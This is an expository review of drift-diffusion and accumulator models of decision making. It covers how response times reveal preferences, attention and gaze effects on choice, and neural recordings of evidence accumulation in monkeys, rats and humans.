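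People take longest to choose between options they value almost equally, even though these choices matter least to them. In an accumulator model, this happens because they cannot tell in advance that the options are tied, and the accumulated evidence drifts slowly, so it takes a long time to reach a threshold.

### What the time adds to a choice

When economists apply the diffusion model to preferences, they usually take the drift rate v to be the difference in utility between the two options. With σ = θ = 1, the formulas for errors and mean decision time give the first three columns below. The last column is the share of the statistical information about v that the choice alone provides, without its response time.

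| Utility difference v | Person chooses the better option | Mean decision time (s) | Information in the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 85% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 55% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 15% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.5% |

Near indifference, a small change in the drift rate v shifts the choice probability a good deal but hardly affects the response time, so the time adds little information about preference. When the preference is strong, the choice is almost certain and only the time still changes with v. Two people with utility differences of 2 and 4 will probably make the same choice twenty times in a row, but the second will decide about twice as fast.

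Suppose two people each choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, one after deliberating for 1 second and the other after 4. Their choices alone cannot show who has the stronger preference. Let both have a threshold of 2, with σ = 1. In the diffusion model, the likelihood of this choice at time t depends on v only through

exp(θv − v²t/2),

which is highest when v = θ/t. The best estimates are therefore 2 for the fast person and 0.5 for the slow one. They are rough, because the likelihood has the shape of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1/√t, which is 1 for the fast person and 0.5 for the slow one. If every value of v was equally plausible beforehand, the fast person has the stronger preference with a probability of 91%. There is also a 16% chance that the slow person really prefers the $25, compared with 2% for the fast one. Konovalov and Krajbich's data fit this, since people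 were more likely to reverse a slow choice when they saw the same question again.

The comparison fails if the two people's thresholds differ. With a threshold of 1 for the fast person and 4 for the slow one, both estimates of preference strength equal 1. With thresholds of 1 and 6, the slow person has the stronger preference. The threshold can't be inferred from a single choice, so the researcher needs many choices of varying difficulty from each person, or a reason to think that people are about equally cautious.

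Konovalov and Krajbich tested whether such differences hide the information about preferences in practice. In one experiment, 61 people faced the same first question about a gamble, and their response times on that question helped rank them by how much they disliked losses. The researchers also ranked people using only the questions to which most people gave the same answer. Both rankings agreed significantly with rankings based on all of each person's choices.

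Response times can reveal preferences even when the researcher does not see the choices. Suppose two people take equally long to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. The later payment then rises to $50. This makes the decision easier for someone who wanted to wait and harder for someone who wanted the $25, so the person who slows down is the impatient one.

### Preferences and the shape of the noise

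Economists can't always infer which option a person prefers from how often they choose it. In a random utility model, the difference between the utilities of two options varies from one choice to the next, and its average represents the person's preference. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 1 unit on 60% of mornings and worse by 3 units on the other 40%. Tea's average advantage is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 units, so the person usually drinks tea but on average prefers coffee.

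This cannot happen if the utility differences vary symmetrically around their average, as the standard logit and probit models assume. But nobody can observe utility, so choice frequencies cannot confirm the symmetry, and without some assumption about the shape of the noise, we can infer nothing about the average from them. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how response times can replace that assumption.

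Asymmetry can arise under ordinary assumptions. In one example, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 5% chance of $20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. The person takes the certain dollar 60% of the time, even though the gamble has the higher average utility.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that people decide faster when the utility difference at that moment is larger, whichever option it favors, but the researcher does not need to know how much faster. In the tea example, the coffee choices should then be quick, because when coffee wins, it wins by a wide margin. If they are slow, this explanation is wrong.

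Let p be the proportion of choices of x over y, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the proportions of the x choices and the y choices that have occurred by time t. If

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · F_x(t) for every t,

the average utility of x is at least as high as that of y, whatever the shape of the noise. In other words, if we count choices from the fastest to the slowest, x must never fall behind y. Suppose tea wins on 60 mornings out of 100, and 12 of those choices take less than a second. If 8 of the coffee choices are equally quick, the condition holds at that point. If 16 are, it fails, and no conclusion follows.

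In the proof, a choice of x by time t means that x's utility advantage over y at that moment was at least some amount w, and w is larger for earlier t. The condition therefore implies that, for every w, x has an advantage of w or more at least as often as y does. x's average utility advantage over y is the sum of these differences in frequency over all values of w, so it cannot be negative.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition always holds for the better option when the data come from a random utility model with symmetric noise, or from a diffusion model with constant or falling thresholds. An economist who assumes a logit model therefore loses nothing by using the condition. Real data may often meet it too, because people tend to be slower when they choose the option they choose less often. Decision field theory attributes this pattern to where attention starts. But the condition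 can never reveal a preference for the less frequent choice, so in the gamble example it only prevents the economist from wrongly concluding that the person prefers the certain dollar.

### Predicting choices nobody has observed

If the noise is symmetrical, response times can also reveal a preference between two options that the person has never compared. Suppose a person usually chooses pizza over both soup and salad, quickly over soup but slowly over salad. Salad must then be closer to pizza in value, and so better than soup. Since response times vary, "quickly" needs a definition, and neither the mean nor the median is suitable. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the right measure is the time by which a fraction (1 − p)/p of the pizza choices have occurred, where p is the probability of choosing pizza. The fraction is a quarter if the person chooses pizza 80% of the time, and two-thirds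 if 60%.

If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, response times predict exact choice probabilities. Suppose a person chooses A over C 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The researcher finds the time by which 1/(2 × 0.6), or 83%, of the choices of B over C have occurred. If 95% of the choices of A over C have occurred by then, the person should choose A over B with probability 0.90 × 0.95, or 86%. Luce's rule gives the same answer here, but it assumes a particular shape for the noise.

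*Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) compared a diffusion model, fitted to choices and response times, with a logit model fitted to choices alone. In both experiments, the diffusion model better predicted choices that had not been used to fit it. It also predicted the response times of those choices, which a logit model cannot do. Clithero's earlier summary, in *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, adds that the gain was small for items of very similar or very different value and substantial in between. The choice formula explains this pattern, since with θ = 1, overestimating v by a quarter changes the predicted probability from 55% to 56% when v is 0.1, from 73% to 78% when v is 0.5, and hardly at all when v is 4.

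### Testing the diffusion model on choices

Predictions like Clithero's depend on the diffusion model being at least roughly right. In 2020, Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues, in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, published a statistical test that lets the threshold change over time in any way. Let p(t) be the probability of choosing x among decisions that end at time t. With σ = 1, the model implies

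v² = average of (2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p)), divided by twice the mean decision time,

θ(t) = ln(p(t) / (1 − p(t))) / (2v).

If the person chooses x 88% of the time at every decision time and takes 0.76 seconds on average, the drift rate v and the threshold θ are both 1. No other drift rate and threshold could produce these data, so they also determine the whole distribution of decision times in the model. About 4% of decisions must last longer than two seconds. If 10% last that long, no diffusion model with a fixed drift rate is correct. The test compares the observed decision times with times simulated from the recovered drift rate and threshold.

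Fudenberg and colleagues ran the test on simulated data sets of 1,000 choices between the same two options. Some data sets came from diffusion models and some from a Poisson process, in which each option has a constant chance of winning at every moment. The table shows how often the test rejected the diffusion model at the 5% level.

| Shape the test allows for the threshold | Diffusion, constant threshold | Diffusion, falling threshold | Poisson process |
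|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| No change of slope | 6% | 14% | 98% |
| One change of slope | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| Two changes of slope | 11% | 9% | 28% |

A test that allows only a constant threshold correctly rejects data from a diffusion with a falling threshold. If the test lets the threshold change slope twice, it accepts data from diffusions with either kind of threshold about 90% of the time, but it also fails to reject data from a Poisson process 72% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 choices are too few for a reliable test with such flexible thresholds, and few people would choose between the same two snacks that many times. They applied the test only to simulated data, so their results don't show whether real choices between goods come from a diffusion.

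Pairwise choices among several goods would allow a stricter test, because the threshold should follow the same curve for every pair and the drift rates should add up. If the drift rate v is 1 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, it must be 1.5 for A over C. The published test does not check these conditions. It also assumes the same drift rate on every trial, so a person whose choices and response times fit Ratcliff's full model, in which the drift rate varies between trials, could fail it.

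### The ratio of choice to time

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, estimate preferences from a single ratio. Let z be +1 when the person chooses x and −1 when the person chooses y. In the diffusion model, the average of z is tanh(vθ/σ²), so the formula for the mean decision time gives

average of z / mean decision time = v/θ.

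This still holds if the starting point varies around zero from trial to trial, because the variation averages out. The researcher does not need to know the distribution of starting points, whereas the likelihood of that model depends on it and is hard to compute.

In most experiments each pair of options appears only once, so there is nothing to average. Echenique and colleagues instead make the ratio g depend on the attributes of the options, for example as a weight on money multiplied by the difference in money, plus a weight on delay multiplied by the difference in delay. They choose the weights that minimize the sum over all trials of

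t·g²/2 − z·g.

The choice z moves g towards the chosen option, and a long time t moves it back towards zero. For a pair that appears many times, the minimizing g equals the average of z divided by the mean time. Choices alone determine the product vθ, as in the logit model, so combining that product with this ratio gives both v and θ.

The same procedure works for the lognormal race, but the ratio then depends on the overall quality of the two options as well as the difference between them. Increasing both average log speeds by 1 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged and cuts the mean time by 63%. Under this model, a person should therefore choose faster between two excellent restaurants than between two poor ones, whereas a diffusion model with drift equal to the utility difference predicts no difference in speed. Teodorescu and colleagues tested the same contrast with pairs of bright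 and dim patches.

Echenique and colleagues compared the models on an experiment in which 100 people each made about 140 choices between money now and $10 later. They fitted each model to each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict the rest.

| Model | Choices predicted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Diffusion, choices and times | 6.3% |
| Diffusion, choices only | 7.5% |
| Lognormal race | 12.2% |

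Adding response times prevents about one wrong prediction for every two people. The race model's correlation and one distance parameter were fixed at zero, though Echenique and colleagues report that other specifications did not help much. Adding times affected the estimated preferences more consistently. For almost 90% of people, the estimate from choices and times implied more patience than the estimate from choices alone. Echenique and colleagues trust the estimate that includes times more because it predicts better, but a gain of 1.2 percentage points is modest support.

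They also report that about 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which they consider accurate. However, a diffusion model predicts that only about 83% of decision times for equally good options fall in that range, so the model predicted more variable times than people produced. This is possibly because the method treats the whole response time as deliberation, although people spend part of it reading and pressing a key.

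In *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues also estimate utilities, drift rates and thresholds directly from choices and response times. Experimenters using such methods do not need people to rate every item first.

### Recommendations, pooled judgements and reversals

In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use response times and looking times to learn what a person wants from a mobile phone contract. Thirty people compared pairs of contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The method assumes that people choose faster when the contracts differ more in value, and it treats the time spent looking at each feature as a sign of how much that feature matters. They found that models with this timing data matched people's preferences better.

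AI developers often collect similar data by asking people which of two answers is better, then train a reward model to predict the judgements. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to train such a model using response times as a signal of how strongly people prefer one answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) deals with judgements from many people with different tastes, when the data do not record who made which judgement. It applies a diffusion model to each person and tries to estimate the average drift rate.

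Votes alone can fail to show which answer people prefer on average. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer answer A, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards it, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift rate of 2 towards it. With σ = θ = 1, A wins about 52% of the votes, but the average drift rate is 0.25 in favour of B. Response times can reveal the stronger preference for B, because B leads by about two to one among the earliest votes. This inference assumes that everyone has a similar threshold. If A's supporters are more careful, their slower responses do not mean that they care less.

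Response times can also help explain preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Decision field theory traces these reversals to the search for a price. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reasoned in 2016 that if the mistake lies in the pricing, reversals should occur mainly when the two gambles are close in value, so the choices should be slow. Their data confirmed this prediction.

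### Habits, rules and confusion

Echenique and colleagues describe another tradition in economics, associated with Ariel Rubinstein, which uses response times to distinguish instinctive answers from reasoned ones. On that view, a fast choice may involve little weighing of the options. A slow or fast response can have several causes, a difficulty that White and Kitchen (2022) call the reverse-inference problem. They recommend fitting a model to choices and times together instead of interpreting raw times.

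A model helps reveal preferences only if it includes the relevant cause of the choices. Suppose a shopper slightly prefers a new brand, with a drift rate of 0.2 towards it, but habit moves the starting point 0.8 towards the usual brand. With σ = θ = 1, the shopper buys the usual brand 86% of the time and takes 0.4 seconds on average to choose. These data satisfy Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' condition, so an economist using it would conclude that the shopper prefers the usual brand, which is wrong unless we count the habit itself as a preference.

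Someone who follows a rule, such as always taking the money today, can answer without considering the later amount. Konovalov and Krajbich excluded one person who did this on every trial. With enough choices, a researcher can spot such a rule because response times do not rise near any indifference point.

Some comparisons are easy even when the difference in value is small. Nearly everyone quickly takes $10.10 over $10.00. Fitting these choices with a diffusion model that has the same noise for every pair would imply a huge preference for the extra ten cents, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow the noise to differ between pairs. Decision field theory predicts such differences, because no consideration of the two amounts favours $10.00.

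Confusion can instead make a strong preference look weak, since a person may spend a minute on an insurance plan because the small print is hard to follow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues see separating reading time from decision time as a challenge for studies of online shopping. Clithero (2018), in *Response times in economics*, argues that many findings about response times in economics are consistent with the diffusion model. This makes a common mechanism plausible, but it does not rule out habit or confusion in a particular dataset. Researchers can reduce the problem by letting people read the options before the clock starts and by checking that each person's slowest choices are also the least consistent.

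## Do eye movements and brain recordings show accumulation?

Choices and response times come at the end of a decision, so researchers can only infer from them how the accumulated total changed along the way. Eye trackers and electrodes record what happens while a person or animal is still deciding. These recordings can show whether attention pushes the total towards one option, and whether any brain activity grows to a threshold as the total would.

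### Looking at one snack and discounting the other

In decision field theory, attention moves among attributes. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, instead let it move between whole options, where an eye tracker can follow it. In their attentional diffusion model, a total starts at 0, and the person chooses the left snack if it reaches +1 and the right snack if it reaches −1. In each millisecond the total changes by

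d·(r_L − γ·r_R) + noise, while the person looks at the left snack,

−d·(r_R − γ·r_L) + noise, while the person looks at the right snack.

r_L and r_R are the values of the two snacks, and d sets the speed of accumulation. γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the value of the snack the person is not looking at. If γ is 1, gaze makes no difference and the model is the ordinary diffusion model. If γ is 0, the value of the unattended snack has no effect on accumulation.

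Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on 39 students who regularly ate snack foods and had not eaten for three hours. The students rated 70 foods from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices between pairs, looking at each pair for as long as they liked. At the end they ate the food they had chosen on one randomly selected trial. The researchers fitted the model to the even-numbered trials and checked its predictions on the odd-numbered ones.

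The best estimate of γ for the group was 0.3. Suppose the left snack has a value of 5 and the right one 6. With the group's estimates, the total rises by 0.64 per second while the person looks at the left snack and falls by 0.90 per second while they look at the right one, so it moves towards the worse snack whenever they look at it. The next table applies the diffusion model's choice formula to the same estimates, assuming that gaze switches so often that only the share of time spent looking at each snack matters.

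| Share of time on the left option | Values 5 and 5 | Values 5 and 6 | Values 9 and 9 | Values −5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 19% | 22% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | 53% | 78% | 33% |

The figures are probabilities of choosing the left option. A modest imbalance in gaze can outweigh a one-point difference in value. Gaze matters more when both options are good, because γ then discounts a larger value. The effect reverses when both are bad, because discounting a negative value makes it less negative.

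The students' eye movements matched several predictions that the ordinary diffusion model does not make. They usually chose the snack they had looked at last, unless it was much worse than the other, and they more often chose the one they had looked at longer. Students who looked left first more often also chose the left snack more often. The fit to choices and response times alone was less decisive, since setting γ to 1 or 0 lowered the log-likelihood by only 4 and 6 units, respectively, over almost 2,000 trials. Separate fits to each student gave an average γ of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the group figure of 0.3 is a rough guide to any one person.

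### Does looking cause choosing?

Krajbich and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that people look longer at a snack because they already prefer it. Students looked first at the better snack no more often than chance, and a snack's value had no clear effect on how long they looked at it in the middle of a trial. A rival model, in which people look longer at the leading option, reproduced the link between looking time and choice only by predicting too many looks per trial. Even so, Krajbich and colleagues wrote that their data could not establish causation.

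Experimenters can test whether looking affects choice by controlling what people look at. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined such studies of choices between two options. Showing one option for longer raised its share of choices from 50% to 54.1%, and making people look at it last raised the share to 53.2%. Controlling the first look had no detectable effect. Looking therefore influences choice, but much less than the table suggests, where an option with 60% of the looking time is chosen about two-thirds of the time over an equally good one.

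Krajbich's review, *Accounting for attention in sequential sampling models of decision making*, concluded that attention has a causal effect on choice. A later paper he co-wrote, *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026), attributes much of the link between gaze and choice to looks that come after the decision. It proposes that people often make up their minds some time before they press the key, and then look at the snack they have chosen. Fitting the attentional model to such data would overstate the discount on the unattended snack, because the model treats every look as a cause of the choice.

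They tested two predictions of the attentional model on published snack-choice data. The first, visible in the table, is that the last look should predict the choice better when both snacks are highly rated. In four data sets, the link between last look and choice was either unrelated to the snacks' combined value or weaker when that value was high. Gluth and Ting (2023), in *Domain-specific overall value effects on choice behaviors and eye-movements*, had also found a weaker link for better snacks. The second prediction concerns choices of the lower-rated snack. In the model, people usually choose it only when their gaze favors it, so the extra time spent looking at the chosen snack should be longer than in ordinary choices, but it was about the same.

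Zylberberg and colleagues then simulated a model in which gaze follows the decision but does not influence it. This model reproduced both results, as well as the tendency to choose the last snack looked at. It also predicted that gaze would continue to shift towards the chosen snack just after the key press, which happened for most participants. But the model underestimated how well looking time predicts choice. In trials with two or three looks, a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it, although they had probably not yet decided. Combining the two models did not remove the attentional model's errors. Gaze therefore seems to influence the decision early in a trial and reflect it later, but no current model describes both stages correctly.

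If attention influences choice, it could raise an option's value or only make the option easier to see. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed people two flickering fields of dots and asked them to imagine the dots as fish surfacing in two ponds. One group chose the pond where they would rather fish, and was rewarded for the number of fish surfacing at the next instant. The other judged which pond had more fish on average. Participants were told to ignore a red dot that flashed beside one pond for 67 ms, but it affected the first group's choices and eye movements more than the second group's. Since both groups saw the same displays, better vision alone cannot explain the difference. Attention also affects purely visual judgements. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares,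 Perona and Rangel report that manipulating attention in a task about the orientation of lines had a causal effect of roughly the size the model predicted.

The size of the effect also depends on the display. According to *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, hiding the food a person was not looking at roughly doubled the influence of gaze on choice. The discount γ therefore partly reflects how much people can see in their peripheral vision, so it should not carry over unchanged from a laboratory screen to a shop that shows one product at a time.

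The last column of the table contains the model's most vulnerable prediction. In Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026), *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, people chose between two lotteries that could only win money or two that could only lose it. They favoured the lottery they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last, to the same extent in both cases. An earlier experiment had found the predicted reversal with unpleasant foods, but it showed the options one at a time for a fixed period, which Eum and colleagues suspect discouraged direct comparison. They propose that people judge unavoidable losses relative to the worst loss on offer. A loss of $8 then counts as slightly good if the alternative might be $12, and attention works as it does for gains.

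### Attention and the weight of probabilities

People choosing between gambles often act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. Cumulative prospect theory, the leading descriptive theory of risky choice, represents this with a curve that turns each probability into a decision weight. Economists usually interpret the curve as describing how people perceive probabilities or how optimistic they are.

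Biased attention can also produce nonlinear probability weighting in fitted models. In *Nonlinear Probability Weighting Can Reflect Attentional Biases in Sequential Sampling* (2021), Veronika Zilker and Thorsten Pachur simulated choices from the attentional diffusion model, with attention biased towards one of the two options, and then fitted prospect theory to the choices. The simulated decision-makers did not distort probabilities, but the fitted weighting curve was lower and more strongly bent when attention favoured the safe option than when it favoured the risky one.

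For example, someone with γ = 0.3 chooses between $5 for certain and a chance of $10, and spends 60% of the time looking at the $5. The average drift is zero when the gamble's expected value is $6.21, so the person is indifferent when the chance of winning is 62%. An analyst without gaze data would conclude that a 62% chance feels like 50% to this person. If the person instead spent 60% of the time looking at the gamble, the analyst would conclude that a 40% chance feels like 50%. In the first case, the person appears to give every probability below 100% about a fifth less weight but certainty its full weight, which looks like a special preference for sure things.

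Zilker and Pachur also reanalysed many earlier experiments and found that people whose attention was unevenly divided between options had the kinds of curve the simulations predicted. *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice* (Zilker and Pachur, 2022) adds that attention to single attributes matters too, with people who spent longer looking at the probabilities having less distorted curves. *Attribute attention and option attention in risky choice* reports that these two kinds of imbalance are at most weakly related and affect the curve separately, so very different patterns of attention can produce the same curve.

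These links are correlations, and a person who likes certainty may look at the sure option for that reason. *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* prompted participants to choose when they were looking at a particular option. Participants treated 100 certain points as equal to a 50% chance of 283 points when prompted while looking at the safe option, and to a 50% chance of 266 points when prompted while looking at the risky one. If value is proportional to points, the weight of a 50% chance rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. The timing of the prompt therefore affected choices but left most of the risk aversion in place. The attentional model also does not explain why attention is uneven to begin with, as Zilker and Pachur acknowledge.

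### Neurons that climb to a common level

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, helps to plan eye movements. Many of its neurons fire when a monkey is about to look at a particular place. In 2002 Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen recorded such neurons while monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. The monkeys answered whenever they were ready by looking at one of two targets, one of which was at the place the recorded neuron responded to.

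About 200 ms after the dots appeared, the neuron's average firing rate began to climb if the monkey was going to choose that target. It climbed faster when more of the dots moved together, as the accumulated total does when the drift rate is higher. It tended to fall when the monkey chose the other target. When Roitman and Shadlen lined the trials up by the moment of the eye movement, the climbing rates reached about the same level roughly 100 ms before the eyes moved, whatever the strength of the motion, as they should if a threshold ends the decision. The 200 ms before the climb and the 100 ms after it add up to a non-decision time of about 300 ms, in line with what the diffusion model usually estimates from behaviour.

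*Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* also describes how differences in firing between trials grow steadily during the decision, as they should if noise accumulates. Under speed pressure, firing starts higher and an urgency signal raises it further, but it still ends at the same level. A lower threshold in a behavioural model may therefore correspond to a higher starting point in the brain, because only the distance between starting point and threshold affects the decision. Timothy Hanks and colleagues measured these changes in the neurons and put them into a diffusion model instead of estimating them from the monkeys' behaviour.

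The recordings do not favour the diffusion model over every race model. Neurons for the two targets behave like two competing totals, not one. Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, showed that a wide class of networks in which two groups of neurons compete until one wins behaves approximately like a single total X that follows

dX = (c₀ + c₁X + c₃X³) dt + σ dW.

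The constant c₀ is proportional to the difference between the inputs to the two groups, so it acts as the drift rate. The constant c₁ depends on the input they share, and when it is positive, an early lead reinforces itself. Bogacz and colleagues had derived the plain diffusion model from simpler, linear networks. The cubic term comes from modelling the neurons more realistically, and the equation fitted behaviour in the moving-dots task very well.

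### Ramps or jumps

All these firing rates are averages over many trials, and an average can climb smoothly even if no single trial does. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times per second until the monkey suddenly decides and 60 times per second afterwards, and the jump is equally likely to come at any time between 200 and 800 ms.

| Time (ms) | Trials that have jumped | Average firing rate | Standard deviation across trials |
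|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 350 | 25% | 30 | 17 |
| 500 | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 650 | 75% | 50 | 17 |
| 800 | 100% | 60 | 0 |

Sudden jumps at different times on different trials can average to a perfect ramp. If stronger motion confines the jumps to between 200 and 500 ms, the ramp is twice as steep, as in the recordings. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that the gradual drift of gaze towards the chosen snack can likewise be an average of sudden shifts at different times.

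The spread across trials could distinguish the two accounts, because it rises and then falls in the table but keeps growing in a diffusion. However, a single neuron fires too irregularly to show its underlying rate on one trial. In a tenth of a second, a neuron firing at 40 spikes per second produces four spikes on average, give or take two, which is hard to tell apart from the average of two it would produce before a jump or six after it.

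In 2015 Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the spikes of individual LIP neurons. In one, the firing rate followed a diffusion to a threshold, and in the other it jumped once. The jumping model described about three-quarters of the neurons better. Shadlen and colleagues replied that the analysis made unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that jumps explain other findings less well than accumulation does. Latimer and colleagues answered that they had claimed only a better statistical description of these spike trains. In 2019 David Zoltowski, Latimer and others fitted more flexible versions of both models and found that jumps described some neurons better and curved ramps described others better.

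Recording many neurons at once gets around the problem, because their irregular firing averages out within a single trial. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and their irregularities are independent, averaging reduces the error of two spikes to 0.2. Natalie Steinemann, Shadlen and colleagues (2024) recorded hundreds of LIP neurons at once during the moving-dots task. On individual trials, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity drifted and fluctuated as a diffusion process would, and its path helped to predict the monkey's choice and response time. The signal came mainly from a small group of neurons whose preferred locations covered the targets. This is the best evidence so far that a signal in LIP accumulates gradually on single trials, though it does not show that every neuron there does so.

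The newest large recordings suggest that both sides of the dispute were partly right. Thomas Luo, Carlos Brody and colleagues (2025) recorded from the frontal cortex and striatum of rats that listened to clicks on their left and right and reported which side had more. At first the clicks drove the neurons' joint activity, but then the activity changed abruptly and evolved independently of them. Only clicks before the change influenced the rat's choice, so the change looks like the moment when the accumulated total reaches a threshold. Their model of this activity produces some neurons that ramp and others that jump. Mikhail Genkin, Tatiana Engel and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that neurons in monkeys' premotor cortex with very different firing patterns all followed one shared decision variable.

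### Signals on the human scalp

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the summed activity of many neurons. In 2012 Redmond O'Connell, Paul Dockree and Simon Kelly asked people to watch or listen for gradual changes in a stimulus. A positive voltage over the centre and back of the head built up as the evidence accumulated and reached a similar height by the time people responded. It appeared for both sights and sounds, and also when people made no movement, so it does not merely reflect preparation to press a key.

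Each stimulus sets off an early brain response, and the time between that response and the key press varies from trial to trial. When researchers align trials to the key press and average them, these early responses can also smear into a slope that looks like accumulation. Romy Frömer, Amitai Shenhav and colleagues (2024) separated activity tied to the stimulus from activity tied to the key press in a choice between goods, and found no signal that met the requirements for accumulation. The apparent build-up also disappeared when they reanalysed four earlier studies, three of them perceptual. Their method may remove some genuine accumulation too, but a rising average on the scalp is no longer enough to show that accumulation occurred.

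*Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports brain imaging results in which looking longer at an option strengthened signals of accumulated value in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare actions, and partly in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Such imaging is too slow to track accumulation during a single quick decision, but the result is consistent with models that weight accumulated value by gaze.

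### Silencing the neurons

A neuron's activity can track a decision without contributing to it. In 2006 Hanks, Jochen Ditterich and Shadlen stimulated LIP neurons with a weak current while monkeys judged moving dots. The monkeys became slightly more likely to choose the target in the neurons' preferred location, and chose it faster, much as if the accumulated evidence had started nearer to the threshold for that target. This suggests that LIP can influence a decision, but does not establish that monkeys need LIP to make one.

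Leor Katz, Alexander Huk and colleagues (2016) tested this by temporarily silencing neurons with a drug. When they silenced the middle temporal area, which registers visual motion, the monkeys became much worse at judging the dots. Silencing LIP, including the clusters whose activity had resembled accumulation, had no measurable effect on the judgements. The drug was working in LIP, because it changed where the monkeys looked when they could choose freely.

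When Danique Jeurissen, Shadlen and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, the monkeys' choices did become biased. The bias faded within and across sessions, even though the neurons were still silent. Other areas seem to take over, which would explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect. This also fits the International Brain Laboratory's 2025 map of more than 600,000 mouse neurons, which showed ramp-like activity before a choice in many parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. LIP is probably one of several places that carry the running total of evidence, so silencing it alone may reveal little about whether the brain accumulates evidence.

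The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that triggers eye movements, may detect when activity reaches the threshold. Gabriel Stine, Shadlen and colleagues (2023) recorded from both LIP and the colliculus. Average activity looked similar in the two areas, but on single trials LIP activity followed a diffusion while the colliculus fired in bursts. When they silenced part of the colliculus, LIP activity built up for longer before the monkey answered, as if the mechanism that detects the threshold had become less sensitive.
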